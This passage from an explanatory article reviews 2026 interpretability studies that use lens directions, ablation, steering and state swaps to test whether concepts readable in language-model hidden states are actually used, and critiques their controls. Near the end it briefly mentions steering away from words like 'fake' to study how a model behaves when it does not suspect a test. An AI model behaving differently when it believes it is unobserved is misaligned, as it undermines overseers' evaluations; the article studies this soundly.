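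In several prompts, swapping France for China in the same way also changed the answers for the capital, language and continent to China's. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the hidden state.

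In the clearest case, removing a word's direction made the model more likely to say the word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked for a country the sentence did not describe. Ablating "France" at late layers made the model less likely to say "France", but ablating it at earlier layers made that answer about five times as likely. Removing a different concept from the same category by the same amount had a smaller effect. A simple tendency to say "France" cannot explain the increase, and the model seems to need the early representation to avoid the word.

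Which lens does better also depends on the outcome measured. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens had a roughly twofold lead in ablation effect on multi-step questions. They measured this effect in KL divergence, which counts every change, including damage, but swaps gave the same ranking. In Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues swapped one country for another at the country's token. At layer 20, this gave the new country's capital in 73 per cent of pairs with Jacobian-lens directions and 2 per cent with logit-lens directions. The logit lens was better for pushing the final answer, where Jacobian-lens directions needed 28 layers to do what logit-lens directions did at layer 7.

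### Readable in two places, used in one

Zahedi and colleagues also tested where Gemma uses an intermediate concept. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Jacobian lens shows "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23. "Austin" appears at the last token at layer 26.

Replacing one US state with another in the hidden state at the city token made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs, so replacing Texas with California usually led to "Sacramento". The rate was 98 per cent on a similar set of questions about cities around the world. Random edits never worked. At the last token, where "Texas" was also readable, the swap gave the new capital in at most 8 per cent of the American pairs and 22 per cent of the worldwide pairs. On the Dallas question, the last-token swap made the model answer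 "California".

Copying whole states showed when the information moved. Replacing the state at "Dallas" with one from a question about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24 but not afterwards. Replacing the state at the last token changed the answer only after layer 24. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city token, not the one at the last token. The results fit that conclusion, but the lens-direction swap at the last token might also have failed because a lens direction that late mainly controls the next word, as the answer "California" suggests.

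In the questions about world cities, swapping the country at the city token nearly always changed the answer, so the model must have been using the country. From the readout alone, it had seemed to rely on a memorised link from city to capital, because the capital usually became readable at the last token no later than the country.

Whether editing a readable word changes the model's output depends on the task as well as the position. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet eight passages, including one in Spanish, and edited the hidden state at the question's tokens to replace the passage's language with another. When the edit replaced Spanish with French, the model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted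 into the text. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, whether or not the edit affected them.

### The right content in an unusable form

A state can also contain the right content and still be useless to the next step. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) found this in small three-layer transformers that, like Huginn, run their layers in a loop. The models learned to follow chains of relations between entities, with training only on the final answers.

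One of their two designs keeps the current entity at the position where it gives the answer. At each pass through the loop, the logit lens decoded the correct entity there. When the researchers replaced this state with one from another example, the model usually applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. The result was a new entity that followed from both inputs, which is good evidence that the state carries an intermediate result that the next step uses.

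The other design passes entities along from token to token. When the model had just computed an entity, the score for the correct next step was 0.650. After further passes through the loop, the logit lens still read the same entity correctly 96.9 per cent of the time, but the next-step score fell to 0.038. Adding the average difference between fresh and old states to an old state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031.

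Liang and colleagues ran a matching test in the first design, where the states of relation tokens change once the model has used them. When they gave a relation token the state of a used one before the model had used it, the accuracy of the next step fell to 9.4 per cent. Adding back the average difference between the two states restored accuracy to 93.8 per cent, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4 per cent. The lens gives the entity's name for both the usable and the unusable form, so only the edits could distinguish them. These are tiny models trained for a single task, and it is not known whether large language models mark their intermediate results in this way.

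### Minerva-7B: what the controls can rule out

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested whether a true word appears when a false one is removed. They used Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, and 25 facts, presenting one falsehood about each fact in five ways. The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the question assumed them, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It accepted one to four when the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

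In 25 of the wrong answers, the Jacobian lens still ranked the true name among its top ten words in at least one of the model's later layers. For these prompts, the researchers ablated the false name's direction at every position in all of those later layers and let the model answer again. Two people judged the answers from this edit and from the random control without knowing which was which.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed |
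|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| True name | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The difference between eleven corrections and none is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). Of the other 14 answers, five improved partly, six did not change and three got worse. Eighteen of the 25 prompts used the assumed falsehood, so the result applies mainly to that case.

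The controls are a weaker test than their zero results imply. Ablating a random direction removes very little, because a state is unlikely to point along it. This model has 4,096 dimensions, so the ablation typically removes the state's length divided by √4096, or about 1.6 per cent of that length. Giving the random direction the same length as the lens direction does not help, because ablation depends only on where a direction points. An equal-sized control would have to remove or add as much as the real edit did.

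Removing the true name was also unlikely to produce corrections. Davide and Collovà tried this on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the name disappeared from 99 answers, compared with 3 for a random direction. This suggests that the ablation removes what it should, but it also means that the control blocked the word that would have counted as a success.

A stronger comparison would forbid the false name only at the output step, without changing any hidden state. If that also corrected about 11 answers, internal suppression of the truth would not be needed to explain the corrections, because blocking the model's first choice of word would be enough. This comparison is more important because the paper reports the same 44 per cent success rate for directions taken directly from the unembedding.

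Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe for factual truth that was 77 per cent accurate at layer 10. Ablating the probe's direction corrected no answers, and they conclude that the model does not use the signal the probe detects. But there is little reason to expect that removing a truth signal would correct wrong answers. If the model used the signal, removing it would more likely make correct answers wrong, so the test should include prompts the model had answered correctly.

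### A null result, and whether it had room to be anything else

Jia and Mu (2026) report a more thorough null result in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They inserted a wrong step into a model's written reasoning, cut off the rest and let the model continue. Sometimes the model ignored the error, sometimes it corrected it, and sometimes it followed the error to a wrong answer. Probes on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-IT predicted which would happen better than always guessing the most common outcome.

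The researchers then added the direction that a probe at layer 21 associated with following the error to the model's states, at strengths from −10 to 10. This had no clear effect across 11,556 runs. On examples where the model had ignored the error, none of the 726 runs changed to a wrong answer. Almost all answers stayed wrong on examples where it had followed the error. Random directions gave the same results.

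Steering could only raise the error rate in the examples that ignored the error, which started at 0 per cent, and could only lower it in those that followed the error, which started near 100 per cent. Each group therefore had plenty of room to change in one direction, so a floor or ceiling alone cannot explain the null result. But steering a group in the other direction could not have shown an effect. The 726 runs appear to combine all the steering strengths. If so, fewer than half of them could have revealed an increase in errors.

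The groups may also have been hard to move because the researchers selected them by outcome. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest push along a Jacobian-lens direction that changed a model's answer. The push was smaller for wrong answers than for correct ones in all three models and on all five question sets. For Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia set TriviaQA, it averaged 0.047 times the state's length for wrong answers and 0.151 for correct ones. The size of an effect therefore also depends on how settled the answer was, so a fair test of Jia and Mu's direction would include examples where the model follows the error about half the time. Recording the probability of the wrong answer, as well as whether the answer flipped, would also show shifts too small to flip it.

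A strength of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the hidden state, since it is half the length of a state of length 20 but only 1 per cent of a state of length 1,000. If neither the real nor the random direction has an effect, the edit may be too weak. To check, the researcher needs a third direction known to change the model's behaviour at that strength. Jia and Mu's closest test to this steered along eight directions at once. At its strongest setting, it changed 14 of the 57 examples that had followed the error, about 25 per cent. Steering can therefore affect this behaviour to some extent, and the null result applies only to the single direction, not to everything the probe might be detecting.

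### How an intervention can mislead

Any edit can disrupt the model by creating a state it would never produce, as zeroing a hidden reasoning step can. The pushes in Zahedi and colleagues' experiment were as long as the state itself, while their swaps of countries and companies changed it by only 1 to 5 per cent of its length. A state copied from another prompt has natural values, but the states around it still belong to a different question.

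Steering can damage a model's other abilities even when its output stays fluent. When Nanda, Blank and Bhatia steered Qwen against the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" that appear at ambiguous sentences, the model missed puns and failed to rhyme. They used the strongest setting at which the model still wrote coherently and compared only answers that stayed on topic, but Nanda notes that it is always hard to rule out that steering has just broken something. A good check is to apply the same steering to a task of similar difficulty that should not depend on the concept.

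Other parts of the model can also undo an edit. If a researcher removes "France" at layer 15, a later layer may recompute it from "champagne", leaving the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses the removed state. Komanduri and colleagues steer the last ten layers together partly for this reason, and clamping serves the same purpose. Both methods make the total change larger, which raises the risk of unnatural states.

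Incomplete removal is just as common, since a lens direction only approximates the direction the model uses. Suppose the model represents France along $u$, but the lens gives $\hat v=0.8u+0.6e$, where $e$ is an unrelated direction at a right angle to $u$. A state of $5u$ has a component of 4 along $\hat v$, and ablation leaves

$$5u-4(0.8u+0.6e)=1.8u-2.4e$$

More than a third of the concept remains, and the edit has added a component that was not there before. Subtracting 6.25 units of $\hat v$ would remove the rest of France but add $-3.75e$. As Nanda points out, stronger steering can compensate for incomplete removal, but it also magnifies the error in the direction.

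Zahedi and colleagues had Gemma give the opposite of a word or translate it into French. Swapping the word using either lens's direction succeeded in at most 7 per cent of cases, but copying the word's whole hidden state from another prompt worked 80 to 88 per cent of the time, so the state contained the information and the model used it. The Jacobian lens ranked these words poorly at their own tokens until the middle layers or later, especially words with many meanings. By then, the model had often already passed the necessary information to later tokens. The researchers therefore recommend checking that the lens can read a word at its own token before using the lens's direction to swap it.

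Finally, steering may only make the model more or less likely to write a certain word, and that word may then change everything that follows. Nanda raises this concern about experiments that remove directions for words such as "fake" to see how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If the model writes out its reasoning, the edit may only stop it from writing that the situation looks fake, which then changes the rest of the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the effect before the model writes any new text, or by comparing the edit with a run that blocks the same words only at the output step.

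### What a positive and a null result license

If swapping France for Italy gives "Rome" and the controls behave as expected, a researcher can conclude that on this kind of question, at these layers and positions, later computation depends on what the lens reads as "France". The stronger claim that the model finds the country before the capital also requires that swapping Paris for Rome works only at later layers. Neither result shows that the direction captures the whole concept, that the model has no other route to the answer, or that it uses the country in other tasks. With a success rate of 70 per cent, the test also gives no evidence of this dependence for the remaining 30 per cent of questions.

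If the model still answers "Paris" after the swap but answers "Rome" when the researcher copies in the whole state from the prosecco prompt, the model uses something in that state that the lens direction doesn't capture. If copying the whole state also fails, even though the prosecco prompt produces "Rome" by itself, the answer probably doesn't depend on that state alone. The model may have read the country earlier, or it may hold the country at several positions at once, which the researcher can test by editing those positions together.

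When an edit doesn't change the output, that supports "readable but not used" only if the edit was shown to remove or replace the information, later layers did not restore it, and the output could have changed. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the task and the place in the model that were tested. In the Spanish passage, for example, the same edit did not affect the continuation but did change which author the model named.
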